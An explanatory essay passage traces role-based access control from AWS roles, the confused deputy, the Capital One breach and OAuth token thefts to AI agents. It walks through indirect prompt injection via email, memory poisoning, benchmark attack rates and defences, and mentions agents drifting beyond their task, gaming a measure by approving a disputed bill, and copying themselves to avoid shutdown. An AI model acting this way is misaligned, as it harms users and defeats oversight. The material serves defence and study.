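Diaz's order to pay her kitchen builder at least comes from the treasurer, but many requests now come from a program or another company, neither of which appears in personnel records. This became common when organisations began to rent computers and storage from cloud providers. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, has issued short-lived credentials for such requests since 2011, and its system of roles depends on them.

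A role in the 2004 standard has members who hold it until an administrator removes them, but a cloud role has no such members. AWS's current documentation page *IAM roles* describes a role as an identity with its own permissions that is "intended to be assumable by anyone who needs it". The role has no password or other lasting credential. A person or program that takes it on receives temporary credentials, which expire after a limited time.

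Diaz gives up her own permissions while she uses a cloud role and gets them back when she leaves it. RBAC96 would have let her have several roles active at once, but AWS allows only one at a time, much like the systems that Li, Byun and Bertino wanted the role standard to accept.

### Two policies

Each role belongs to an account, which is one customer's separate area of the cloud with its own users and data. Two documents are attached to the role:

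- The trust policy lists who may take on the role. It can name users, other roles, whole accounts or Amazon's own services.
- The permissions policy lists what the role may do.

They do roughly the same work as the relations UA and PA in RBAC96. Suppose the city runs its payment system on AWS and creates a role called Treasurer. Diaz approves a payment as follows:

1. She signs in under her own name and asks to take on the Treasurer role.
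2. AWS checks that the role's trust policy allows this. If she belongs to a different account from the role, an administrator there must also have given her permission to take it on.
3. AWS sends her temporary credentials, which include a session token.
4. Her software attaches the token to every request. AWS uses the token to validate the credentials, and checks the permissions policy to see whether the role may approve payments.

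The role is an object in step 2 and a principal in step 4. To replace Adams with Diaz, the city changes a name in the trust policy and leaves the permissions policy unchanged. The power to appoint a treasurer therefore belongs to whoever can edit the trust policy.

### How long a session lasts

According to AWS's *Methods to assume a role*, a session normally lasts an hour. A user can request anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set between one and 12 hours.

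AWS checks the trust policy only when a session starts. Suppose the Treasurer role allows sessions of up to 12 hours. At 4:45 on Friday afternoon, Adams takes on the role for the full 12 hours, and at five the registrar removes her from the trust policy. She can't start another session, but she can approve payments until 4:45 on Saturday morning. Shortening the maximum at five wouldn't help, because AWS's *Update settings for a role* says that a new maximum applies only from the next time someone takes on the role. An administrator has to revoke the existing sessions separately. The countersigning server of 1992 would have ended Adams's access within half an hour.

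The maximum doesn't apply to programs on many of the servers that customers rent. AWS supplies these servers with credentials for a role and automatically replaces them before they expire. Their short lifetime therefore limits a thief who copies the credentials once, but not one who can keep getting new ones from the server.

A role can also take on another role, which AWS calls role chaining. Suppose the city's pension fund has its own account, with a role that can receive and record contributions. The trust policy for that role could name the city's Treasurer role. Diaz would then take on the Treasurer role first and use its credentials to take on the fund's role. The fund would not need to know who the treasurer is, or change anything when the city replaces her. But it would have to accept anyone who manages to take on the Treasurer role.

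AWS limits a chained session to one hour, but access can last longer if a role's trust policy lists the role itself, because people already using the role can then start a new session. If the Treasurer role's trust policy did this, Adams could keep her access by starting a new session before each one expired. Removing her name from the policy would not stop her, because AWS would treat each request as coming from the Treasurer role. The city would have to revoke her session or remove the role from its own trust policy.

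### A supplier with two customers

Suppose the city hires a company to analyse its spending. The supplier has many customers, each of whom creates a role in its own account that the supplier can take on. One of the others is a property developer who would like to read the city's ledger. The attack, which follows an example in AWS's *The confused deputy problem*, takes four steps:

1. The city creates a role that can read the ledger. Its trust policy names the supplier's account. The city tells the supplier the role's name.
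2. The supplier takes on the role whenever the city wants a report.
3. The developer learns or guesses the name of the city's role, which isn't a secret, and gives it to the supplier as the name of its own role.
4. The developer asks for a report. The supplier takes on the city's role, and AWS allows this because the request comes from the supplier's account. The developer receives a report on the city's ledger.

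As with the compiler Hardy described, the customer gives only a name, and the supplier, as the deputy, provides the right to use it. The trust policy checks that the request comes from the supplier, but not on whose behalf it is made. *Demystifying AWS’ AssumeRole and sts:ExternalId* (2019), from the security consultancy NCC Group, explains that the supplier needs a way to prove to the role's owner which customer it is acting for.

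AWS provides one in the form of an external ID, an identifier that the supplier gives to each customer. Suppose the city's is 12345 and the developer's is 67890. The city adds a condition to its trust policy:

> The supplier's account may take on this role if the request contains the external ID 12345.

Whenever the supplier takes on a role, it includes the ID of the customer who asked for the work. The developer can still give the supplier the name of the city's role, but can't change the ID that goes with the request:

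| Who asks the supplier for a report | Role name the customer gave | External ID the supplier sends | Result without the condition | Result with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | City's role | 12345 | allowed | allowed |
| Developer | City's role | 67890 | allowed | refused |

The ID works even if the developer knows it, because the supplier chooses each ID and attaches it to the request. If the supplier let customers type in their own IDs, the developer could type 12345, and only secrecy would protect the city. AWS doesn't treat the ID as a secret, and anyone with permission to view the role can read it. Confusingly, the same page of documentation recommends an identifier that only the customer and the supplier know and that nobody could guess.

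The supplier's software must also look up the ID by the customer who is asking. If it uses the name of the role instead, it will send 12345 with the developer's request, and AWS will allow it. The condition is also optional, so a city that forgets to add it has no protection. AWS advises suppliers to test each new role by trying to take it on without the correct ID, and not to store the role's name if the attempt succeeds.

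The external ID doesn't protect the city from the supplier itself. A dishonest employee or an intruder who can use the supplier's account can send 12345 just as the supplier does. The permissions policy then limits the damage, which is a good reason to let the supplier read the ledger but not change it.

Amazon's own services can be confused deputies too. CloudTrail, which logs activity in an account, can write its logs to storage in a different account. If the city's storage accepts anything from CloudTrail, another customer who knows the storage's name can have CloudTrail write unwanted logs there. AWS services therefore identify in their requests the account they are acting for, so the city can accept only logs from its own account.

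### Capital One, 2019

In March 2019, an outsider copied data from Capital One, a US bank that rented servers and storage from a cloud provider. Capital One estimates that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada. Most of the data came from credit card applications, but it also included about 140,000 Social Security numbers.

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement, describes three commands that a wrongly configured firewall let an outsider run on one of the bank's servers. The first obtained credentials for a role whose name included "WAF", the usual abbreviation for a web application firewall. The second used the role to list more than 700 storage folders. The third copied the contents of folders the role had permission to read.

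The server could not reserve the credentials for the program that needed them. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* states that every application running on a server can access its role credentials. The server therefore acted as a confused deputy, carrying out an outsider's command with its own authority. The outsider then had the credentials and could use them without further deception.

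The requests to list and copy folders should have failed the access check, but the cloud provider allowed them because the credentials were valid and the role had the necessary permissions. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) charged that by sending the commands, the outsider implicitly represented them as coming from users with permission to send them. It also alleged that the outsider had copied data from more than 30 organisations. According to CyberScoop, a court convicted the outsider, a former AWS engineer, and ordered her to pay $40.7 million in restitution.

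The bank's logs contained signs of a problem. Martini reported that the role did not normally list folders, and that some of the commands came through Tor, a network that hides where users are. A rule that accepted the role's credentials only from the bank's own network would have blocked those commands, though the outsider might then have tried to send them through the server. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, when a stranger emailed to say that its data seemed to be on a public website.

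It isn't clear why a firewall's role could read credit card applications. If the firewall didn't need that access, this was another case of the unused permissions that build up in large organisations.

### Stolen tokens, 2025 and 2026

Many online services let a customer authorise another company's software to use her account without giving it her password. The usual method, OAuth, gives the software a token that stands for the customer's consent. The software often also receives a refresh token, which it uses to get a new token when the first one expires.

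Salesforce runs customer databases for other companies, many of which had connected them to Drift, an AI chat agent from Salesloft. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's first-hand account, reports that attackers used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from these databases between 8 and 18 August 2025, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems, including AWS. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all the tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

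Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in Salesforce's core platform. The customers had approved Drift and the tokens were genuine, so Salesforce accepted the requests. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (2026) explains that traffic from an approved connection doesn't set off sign-in alarms and looks like normal automation. An external ID would not have helped, because the attackers had the deputy's own credentials.

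Narrow permissions did help in one respect. The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read a very small number of Google-hosted accounts. They could reach only the mailboxes that their owners had connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation.

Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) summarises Huntress's account of a data theft in June 2026. Huntress, a security company, was one of the victims. Attackers entered the systems of Klue, a market research platform, with a long-unused credential created for a prototype. They changed Klue's software so that it collected the tokens its customers used to connect it to Salesforce, Slack and other services. Klue's customers could have lost data even if they had managed their own staff's permissions perfectly.

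Attackers can also get access without stealing a token. In another series of attacks, which began in mid-2025, callers pretended to be IT support and persuaded employees to approve a malicious program. Salesforce accepted the approvals because those employees had the right to grant access.

### The person behind the role

Cloud roles can also hide who did something. Suppose the city lets Baker take on the Treasurer role when Diaz is away, and Chen finds a suspicious payment in the log. The entry shows the Treasurer role and a session name. Whoever starts the session chooses that name, unless the trust policy requires a particular one. To find the person, Chen has to trace the session back to the request that started it. If the person went through several roles, the entries Chen needs may be in different accounts.

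In April 2021, AWS (2021) introduced a field called source identity, so that administrators would no longer need to piece these entries together. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* describes how it works. For Diaz, the steps would be:

1. She takes on the Treasurer role and gives "Diaz" as her source identity. The city's policies refuse the request if this differs from her user name.
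2. The log records both the role and "Diaz" for each action in the session.
3. If she goes on to take on the pension fund's role, the name stays with her. AWS refuses the request if she tries to change it.

The result resembles "Diaz as Treasurer" in the logic of the early 1990s, because it names both the office and the officeholder. Policies can also check the officeholder's name, so the city could bar one person from a role that others may use.

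AWS doesn't verify the source identity. If the city lets users type whatever they like, Baker can type "Diaz", and the log will attribute Baker's actions to Diaz. Users also can't use AWS's website to switch to a role that requires a source identity, and have to use other tools. The log omits the source identity when one of Amazon's services acts on a person's behalf.

When a supplier acts in the city's account, Chen may learn only which company was responsible. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a newer log field for actions that suppliers take through one form of temporary delegated access. The field contains the supplier's account number but doesn't identify the employee, so Chen would have to ask the supplier who it was.

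None of these fields reveals that a thief has copied Diaz's credentials in the middle of a session. The thief's requests carry both her name and the role's, so the log would have more detail but still attribute those requests to the wrong person.

### A credential is not an appointment

Several steps separate the council's vote for Diaz from the first payment she approves. Each relies on the result of the one before, and the last depends only on her credentials. AWS can verify that it issued them, that they haven't expired and that the role may approve payments, but not that the person using them is the one the council chose.

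Shorter sessions help because people must pass the earlier checks more often. If someone copies Diaz's credentials at ten o'clock and her session ends at eleven, the thief can act as treasurer for at most an hour, unless the trust policy lets a session in the role start another. But each new session is checked against the same trust policy, so shorter sessions don't help if nobody updated the policy after the council replaced Adams.

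## 2023 to 2026: AI agents as deputies

An AI agent widens the gap between Diaz and her credentials, because the program that uses them also chooses what to do with them. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as an email account, a database or a payment system. The user states a goal in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool and writes a call with its arguments, for example "approve payment, order 12". The surrounding software runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next choice.

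Suppose the city sets up an agent for the treasurer's office and gives it one service account. Diaz, Baker and Chen all use the agent, so its account can read the inbox, search the ledger and approve payments. Like Hardy's compiler, the agent gets its authority from the people who installed it and does work for whoever is using it.

An AI agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. The compiler's code was separate from the file name that the customer typed, but a language model receives the city's standing instructions, Diaz's request and the email it has just opened as one stretch of text, any part of which can influence its next call. An outsider can therefore put an instruction in an email or on a web page and wait for an agent to read it. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this attack, known as indirect prompt injection, on working applications in 2023.

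### From an email to a payment

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, trace how one such instruction gets through. In the treasurer's office, the path would be:

1. Diaz asks the agent to summarise the invoices in the office's inbox.
2. The agent opens a message that an outsider wrote.
3. The message contains text asking for a payment.
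4. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that Diaz asked only for a summary.
5. The payment system receives a valid credential and makes the payment.

The payment system can identify its caller, but it can't detect that an email caused the call or that Diaz's request covered only reading. In Hardy's case, one program mixed up two sources of authority. Here the mistake can happen at any handover between people, agents and services, and whether it happens depends on a model that may respond differently if the wording changes slightly.

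### The formal condition

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the confused deputy as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of pairs (source, resource) for which the source may use the resource. When an agent accesses a target for a user, it is a confused deputy if:

> (user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

In their example, an employee asks an agent for everybody's salary. The employee is not allowed to use the personnel database, but the agent is, because it also does administrative work. If it runs the query, the employee gets the salaries. Baker could get an order approved in the same way, by asking an agent whose account can approve payments.

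But the condition covers too much. Hardy's compiler met it every time it wrote to its statistics file, as the programmers intended, because the compiler had a right to that file that the customer lacked. The condition is better read as a warning that somebody should have decided whether this user may cause this action.

It also doesn't cover the email. Diaz may approve payments herself, so the condition isn't met when the agent pays the outsider on her account. Siu and colleagues classify this case separately, as an instruction from an unauthenticated source that leads to an action outside the user's goal. Surapani and colleagues call both cases confused deputies. This is closer to Hardy's meaning, because in both cases the agent uses one party's authority to carry out another's request.

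The wider definition of a secure action that Siu and colleagues give has four parts:

- The user's goal is allowed, and the agent's steps so far have served it.
- The present action serves the goal.
- Every instruction that led to the action came from an authenticated source, or else the action serves the goal anyway.
- No information goes from a source to a place where that source may not send it.

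The exception in the third part lets an agent follow a recipe on a website, because an instruction like "Bake at 350°F" helps the user cook dinner even though it comes from an unauthenticated page. But the second part already requires the action to serve the goal, so the third part never fails unless the second does too. The paper also describes a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which payment card to use. It calls this a violation, although paying serves the shopping goal and so satisfies the third part.

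The main task is therefore to judge whether an action serves the user's goal. Siu and colleagues call the function that makes this judgement an oracle, meaning an ideal that real systems can only approximate. Another language model can stand in for it, but may judge inconsistently when somebody is trying to mislead it. The same problem arose with Diaz's kitchen builder, where an auditor, rather than a program, had to determine what a payment was for.

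### Limiting the agent to everyone's common permissions

A natural remedy is to give the agent only what every party in the chain may do. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, records each step of a delegation with the permissions at that step, and signs the record so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. If Kᵢ is the set of unexpired permissions at step *i*, the agent at the end of the chain has:

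> K* = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

Suppose Diaz passes a task to the main agent, which passes part of it to the finance agent:

| Party | Permissions | Valid until |
|---|---|---|
| Diaz | read inbox, read ledger, approve payments | 17:00 |
| Main agent | read inbox, read ledger | 11:00 |
| Finance agent | read ledger | 10:30 |

At 10:20 the finance agent can only read the ledger, however persuasive the text in the email is, and at 10:40 it can't do even that. Baker can't approve payments, so if Baker had started the chain, no agent in it could approve one either.

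Tallam also requires attenuation at every step, in duration as well as in permissions. If every step follows this rule, the last row of the table is already the intersection. Recalculating it only guards against a step that broke the rule. Attenuation comes from capability systems, and Tallam names the macaroon as its closest predecessor.

The protection depends on permissions being narrowed between the first two rows. If the main agent receives all of Diaz's permissions, the intersection still contains "approve payments", and the email succeeds. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that existing token-exchange standards can record a chain of delegations without reducing what each party may do.

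A person or program also has to translate the request into permissions. Surapani and colleagues note that a user who writes "summarize and send the report" has stated a goal but hasn't listed operations, recipients and times that a machine can check. An ordinary OAuth permission such as "read files" doesn't specify these either. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, attach such limits to the delegation. An agent might be allowed to edit proposals but not budgets, or to read a mailbox only from inside the company's network. The agent acts under its own name and only while a delegation is in force, and the organisation's existing rules still apply. But a person or program still has to choose the right limits for each task.

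Tallam's design checks each delegation against the authority the delegator had when she made it, not the authority she has now. So even if every signature is valid, an agent that Adams starts just before she leaves office can use her authority until the permissions expire, as with a cloud session.

Tallam reports that a test version of the decision software calculated the limits correctly in every trial, within microseconds. The software has not run with live agents on a standard benchmark, so it isn't known how many useful tasks the design would block.

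It would certainly prevent one kind of task. Like the change to Android that Felt and colleagues proposed, it would have stopped Hardy's compiler from writing its own statistics (in the file STAT) as well as from overwriting the billing records (BILL):

> {customer's files} ∩ {customer's files, STAT, BILL} = {customer's files}

An office's agent would have the same problem. The city may want it to record every request in a log that Diaz can't edit, or to tell Baker the total spent on salaries without showing Baker any individual salary. For both tasks, the agent needs permissions that its user lacks. Clark and Wilson's approved transactions work the same way, since a program may change records that its user isn't allowed to change directly.

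The city could keep two chains of authority, one from Diaz for reading invoices and one from the city for writing the log. Each call must then use the right chain, a choice Taos programmers had to make for every message they sent. If a language model made that choice, text in an email could influence it, so it would be safer for ordinary software to fix the chain for each tool in advance.

### A token for each call

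*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that gives the agent no lasting permission to pay anyone. When the model proposes a payment, it must declare a purpose from a fixed list, such as paying a bill. A policy engine, which is ordinary software, then checks the request. The agent must be in good standing, the tool must be listed, and the policy must allow that purpose for that tool. The agent must also have any prerequisite permissions, and the new permission must not be dangerous in combination with one it already has.

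If the request passes every check, the engine signs a token for that agent, session, action and resource. In the sample banking policy, the token lasts 30 seconds and allows one payment. A separate gateway checks the token before it forwards the call. An agent may pass a weaker token to another agent in the same session, for the same action and resource, with no more calls or time than its own token allows.

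The most important check is on the call's arguments. The policy marks sources as trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the text of an email. It also marks some arguments as sensitive, such as the recipient of a payment. If a recipient appears only in untrusted text, the engine refuses the payment. This would stop the outsider who wrote to Diaz's inbox, but it wouldn't stop Diaz from naming a supplier and having the agent pay it.

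The declared purpose adds less protection because the model supplies it. A model misled into paying an outsider can also label the payment as a bill payment.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, starting at 0.8. Each refusal or abnormal result multiplies the score by 0.7, so three in a row lower it to 0.56, 0.39 and then 0.27. After the second, the agent loses its power to change things, and after the third, the system isolates it. Each normal result closes only 1% of the distance to a perfect score of 1. The sample policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, so after one refusal the agent would need 79 normal results before it could pay anyone again. An outsider who can't steal money might still stop the city from paying its bills by sending emails that provoke refusals. Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of the score and report that the legitimate request in each trial still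 went through, but they don't describe an attack of this kind.

They tested the whole system on two sets of tasks. AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks in areas such as banking, travel and email, and 949 cases in which somebody attacks the agent during a task. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacks, for which they constructed 51 ordinary tasks. The figures show the agent without and then with AgentCap:

| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded | User's task completed under attack | Loss on ordinary tasks |
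|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 62.2% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 65.4% | 5.9 points |

On AgentDojo, a loss of 7.2 points means that the agent failed seven more of the 97 ordinary tasks. Whether an office would accept that depends on how it handles the failures. AgentCap returns the reason for a refusal to the agent, which can then look for another way to finish the task, and a person could handle the tasks the agent still can't finish.

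The comparison system was Progent, which has a model write a least-privilege policy from the user's request and then enforces it on every call. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.0% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap and about 81.4% with no protection. Its policies often allowed only the values the model had expected, so it refused legitimate calls.

This comparison favours AgentCap because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, while Progent had to write a policy for each request as it arrived. Suresh and Gao did fix their policies before the tests, but a city can't know in advance everything its treasurer will ask for next year. Each result also comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance.

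Some of the attacks that still worked with GPT-4o only required the agent to write a misleading answer, which no check on tool calls can catch. Others used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that the policy hadn't labelled as untrusted.

Policies can also be too strict. A program that analyses them found one under which nobody could delete a customer, because the permission to do so required a second permission that the policy forbade holding at the same time. Like the role constraints of the 1990s, such rules are simple enough for software to check before anyone relies on them.

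### Keeping instructions apart from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, keeps untrusted text out of the decision about what to do. One model, the planner, sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. Another, the quarantined model, reads the untrusted text and picks out values such as names and amounts. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and applies the operator's rules to each tool call.

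For Diaz's request, the planner would write a plan to open each message, extract the supplier and the amount, and display a list. Because the plan has no payment step, an email can put a false amount in the list but can't add a payment.

Other plans give the email more influence. Suppose Diaz asks the agent to approve order 12 if the supplier's email says that the gravel has arrived, and otherwise to wait. Both outcomes are in the plan, and the email determines which one happens, so a dishonest supplier can get the order approved by writing that the gravel has arrived. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering. Its design guarantees that untrusted data can't create a new path, but the data can still affect which existing path the agent takes.

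*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests attacks that corrupt the data an agent relies on, for example by imitating the markers that separate one field from the next. About half of them succeeded against an undefended agent. Separating the two models, as CaMeL does, reduced the success rate to about a quarter, and adding CaMeL's normal data tracking barely lowered it further. Only the strict version, which also tracks indirect influence such as a message affecting which of two branches runs, stopped every attack. However, it needs complete rules about which data may go where, and these are much harder to write for a real office than for a test.

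Such rules can also block the task itself. If Diaz asks the agent to pay the invoices in the inbox, the account numbers have to come from the invoices, which outsiders wrote. *Kairos* (2026) objects that most defences that decide at the moment of a call refuse actions influenced by untrusted content, even when the task requires that influence. The city could get around this by keeping its own register of suppliers and letting the agent pay only accounts in it. An invoice could then determine which registered supplier is paid, but a new supplier could not be paid until a person added it to the register.

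The separation also requires more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen and reports an overhead of 1.88 times in tokens, the units of text that a model processes. The same method applied to another system, Fides, had an overhead of 29.6 times because Fides calls its planner again at every step with the whole history. A fake cookie banner still fooled the adapted agent because the defences couldn't reliably distinguish it from a real one.

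CaMeL is also harder to add to an existing agent than a check on the agent's calls. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) leaves CaMeL out of one comparison because fitting its interpreter and specially written policies into the common test setup would have meant replacing the core of the defence.

The three remedies protect against different people:

| Situation | Intersection | AgentCap's tokens | CaMeL |
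|---|---|---|---|
| Baker asks the agent to approve a payment | refused | depends on the city's policy | depends on the city's policy |
| An email asks for a payment while the agent summarises Diaz's inbox | allowed, if Diaz passed on all her permissions | refused, if only the email names the recipient | refused, because the plan has no payment step |
| The agent writes to a log that Diaz can't edit | refused | allowed, if the policy includes it | allowed, if the policy includes it |

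AgentCap's published token identifies the agent but not the user it works for, so it wouldn't stop the salary example unless the city wrote a separate policy for each kind of user. The intersection handles that case well but doesn't detect instructions that an outsider sends by email. A treasurer's office would need protection from both problems.

### A list of tools is not authorization

Most developers build agents with ready-made frameworks. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, read the public code of three: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payment company Stripe. All three let a developer limit which tools the model can call. None of them, by default, checks whether a particular call with particular values is allowed before running it. ("Capability gate" in the title means a limit on tools, not a capability in Hardy's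 sense.)

LangChain, for example, checks that an account number has the right form, but not that the city has a reason to pay that account. A person approves the call only if the developer adds that step. Stripe's toolkit limits the kinds of action the model can take and uses keys with restricted powers. Within those limits, it passes on the amount, customer and payment that the model chose. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote server, which may apply further checks.

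Baker charged the payroll account through the same gap. Ferraiolo and Kuhn's optional rule would have closed it, and the burden of applying that rule looks more reasonable when a model that has just read a stranger's email is entering the number.

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, draw the same distinction between the tools an agent can call and the actions it may take. They add that permission for one step doesn't carry over to the next. An agent allowed to read a document might not be allowed to send it to an outside service for processing, though both could be steps towards the report the user asked for.

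In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a prepared call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a simulated payment system. The same call was blocked by ScopeGate, a checker that accepts only listed tools, listed values for sensitive arguments and amounts within a limit. For some tools, ScopeGate also requires a key that prevents the same payment from going through twice. The operator writes the lists, and model output may not be added to them.

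ScopeGate refused all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An earlier version had accepted an amount of "not a number", a value computers use for undefined results. The check had tested whether the amount was above the limit, and any such comparison with this value is false. In another test, a model acting as the attacker received the reason for each refusal and tried again over 40 rounds. All 29 of its unauthorized attempts failed.

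There is much less evidence on how often ScopeGate refuses legitimate calls. It allowed all ten in the main control test, but ten successes are compatible with a true refusal rate of about a quarter. Its published procedure also never looks up the user, so if Baker asks for a payment to a listed supplier within the limit, ScopeGate allows it. The city would still need a rule about who may ask.

Where a call is checked also matters. Surapani and colleagues observe that a check close to the model can take account of the task and the conversation, but software that calls the tool by another route bypasses it. A check inside the payment system is much harder to bypass but often receives only the agent's credential. They recommend checks at several points along the call's path. In the treasurer's office, a check next to the model could compare the call with Diaz's request, while the payment system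 enforced the limits that must hold whatever she asked.

### Asking the model to keep to a role

A city could avoid this machinery by writing the rules into the agent's instructions: Baker may prepare payments, Diaz may approve them, and Chen may only read. Many role systems began as written rules like these, and one advantage of a language model is that it can read them.

Surapani and colleagues argue that such a prompt can't be the enforcement point, because a model follows instructions with some probability, nobody can prove that it will follow them for every possible input, and its answer doesn't leave the record of a decision that an auditor needs. They accept that training models to rank instructions by source reduces unauthorized calls, and they recommend it as a first filter.

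Mellafe Zuvic tested 27 models by having them read text that presented an unauthorized action as necessary for the user's task. The 15 leading models attempted the action in 18.9% of cases on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. Individual rates ranged from 0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 100% for GPT-4o mini. The test counted attempts in a simulated environment, not successful thefts.

The wording had a large effect. GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of cases when the text demanded it, and in every case when the text presented it as part of the task. Mistral Large's rate rose from 3% to 46%. A well-written false invoice is therefore likely to be more dangerous than an email that orders the agent to ignore its instructions. These figures come from one researcher's own collection of short scenarios, and the averages have no margins of error, so the ranking of individual models is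 less reliable than the general pattern.

The test measured whether models could resist outsiders, not whether they remembered that Baker may not approve payments. Siu and colleagues criticize current benchmarks for rarely specifying the agent's role, who has been authenticated, or what information may go where. Without these details, a test can't show whether an agent kept to its role. An agent that refuses every suspicious request might score well even if it also refuses legitimate requests from the treasurer.

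Roles are even harder to handle when users describe their own. If Baker types, "I took over from Diaz this morning. Approve order 12," the claim might be true, but the model can't verify it from the message alone. Siu and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a service agent to reveal how the company sets its prices. The agent should refuse, but the same request could be legitimate from an internal auditor. The right response depends on who is asking, which a claim in the message can't establish.

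An agent can also act on a false claim long after receiving it. In another of their examples, an agent reads a malicious document stating that a user called Alice has temporary administrator rights, and stores this in its memory. When Alice later asks for access to a database, the agent finds the note and grants it. The permission table never changed, but the agent relied on its own inaccurate copy, much as a payment system might go on accepting Adams because of an old copy of the personnel records. Tests that clear the memory between tasks can't detect this.

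Zhou and Zhang suggest a useful rule that information may influence a decision without granting authority. A trusted staff directory can provide evidence about who the treasurer is. A document the agent happened to open can supply facts for a report but can't appoint anyone. For Baker's message, the software should take the user's identity from the sign-in, look up the office in the city's register, and pass the result to the checker separately from the conversation. Baker's claim could then prompt the agent to explain how to have the register updated, but it couldn't release the payment.

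Surapani and colleagues warn that if the agent supplies the attributes that an access rule depends on, such as the purpose of a request, the rule relies on statements by the model it is supposed to control.

### A deputy that is not confused

An agent can also exceed its task when no outsider has misled it. Siu and colleagues distinguish several forms of this with invented examples. In task drift, a cooking agent told to order ingredients also buys a frying pan because the recipe recommends one. In another form, an agent asked only for recipe ideas looks up the user's medical records, which it is authorized to access. In the most serious form, agentic misalignment, the agent pursues a goal of its own, for example by copying itself to another computer to avoid being shut down.

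None of these agents has mixed up two people's authority. In the last case, the agent gave itself the instruction, which it had no right to do. Better tracking of who asked for what would show that no user had asked, but it wouldn't explain why the agent acted or stop it from trying again.

Limits on permissions still help, because they don't depend on the reason for a call. Mellafe Zuvic points out that even if an attacker has secretly altered a model during training, the checker refuses an unlisted account, whether an email or the model itself caused the call. An agent that may only read the inbox can't pay anyone, whatever led it to try. This is a strong argument for giving agents few permissions even when nobody expects an attack.

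Separating instructions from data helps much less against an agent that acts on its own goals. CaMeL trusts its planner because the planner reads only the user's request. If the planner itself adds an unwanted step, CaMeL treats that step as part of the trusted plan. AgentCap accepts the purpose that the model declares, so an agent with a different goal can declare an approved purpose.

Drift can also consist of steps that are each allowed. In one example from Siu and colleagues, an agent copies a sensitive file into a shared folder and later opens that folder to everyone. Each step might serve the user's goal, but together they expose the file. *Bounded Agents* and several similar designs therefore keep a history of the session and forbid certain combinations of steps, much as the 1992 payment rule used a record of who had started each payment. These designs block only the combinations that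 someone anticipated.

Suppose Diaz tells the agent to clear the backlog of payment orders before the end of the month, and the agent approves a disputed bill along with the others to empty the queue. Surapani and colleagues point out that developers train agents on measurable substitutes for what they want, and that some agents learn to satisfy the measure while defeating its purpose. An empty queue is such a measure. Every check described above would allow the payment, because the supplier is in the register, the amount is within the limit, and Diaz has delegated the power to approve. Only someone who knew about the dispute could tell that the payment was wrong.

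## 2025 to 2026: an AI that serves an office

A permission check can allow a payment that anyone who knew the facts would stop. In 2025 two groups of writers proposed that AI systems take on part of this judgment by considering whether an order is legal or official before carrying it out.

### Two proposals

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned about leaders who replace their staff with AI systems. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them may refuse. AI systems that did the same work might obey one person in everything, which they call singular loyalty. They have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts, and they worry more about armies than finance offices, but the treasurer's office has a small version of the same problem. If Adams tells Baker to pay Adams's kitchen builder with the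 city's money, Baker can refuse or tell Chen, but an AI agent doing Baker's job might make the payment.

Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to comply with the law and the organisation's processes and, if possible, to follow only orders that match the institution's official purposes. In government, this means working for the public and not for the private or political benefit of a person or party. In a company, the AI wouldn't help executives escape oversight by the board or shareholders. Developers could write these rules into a model spec, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and guides its training. Governments and AI companies could also put them in contracts.

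O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose a different limit. An agent should be loyal to the people it works for but refuse their illegal orders. The researchers are especially concerned about government, where legal immunity often protects officials and the state from being held to account afterwards. They call government agents without such a limit "AI henchmen". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, argue that it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with government power.

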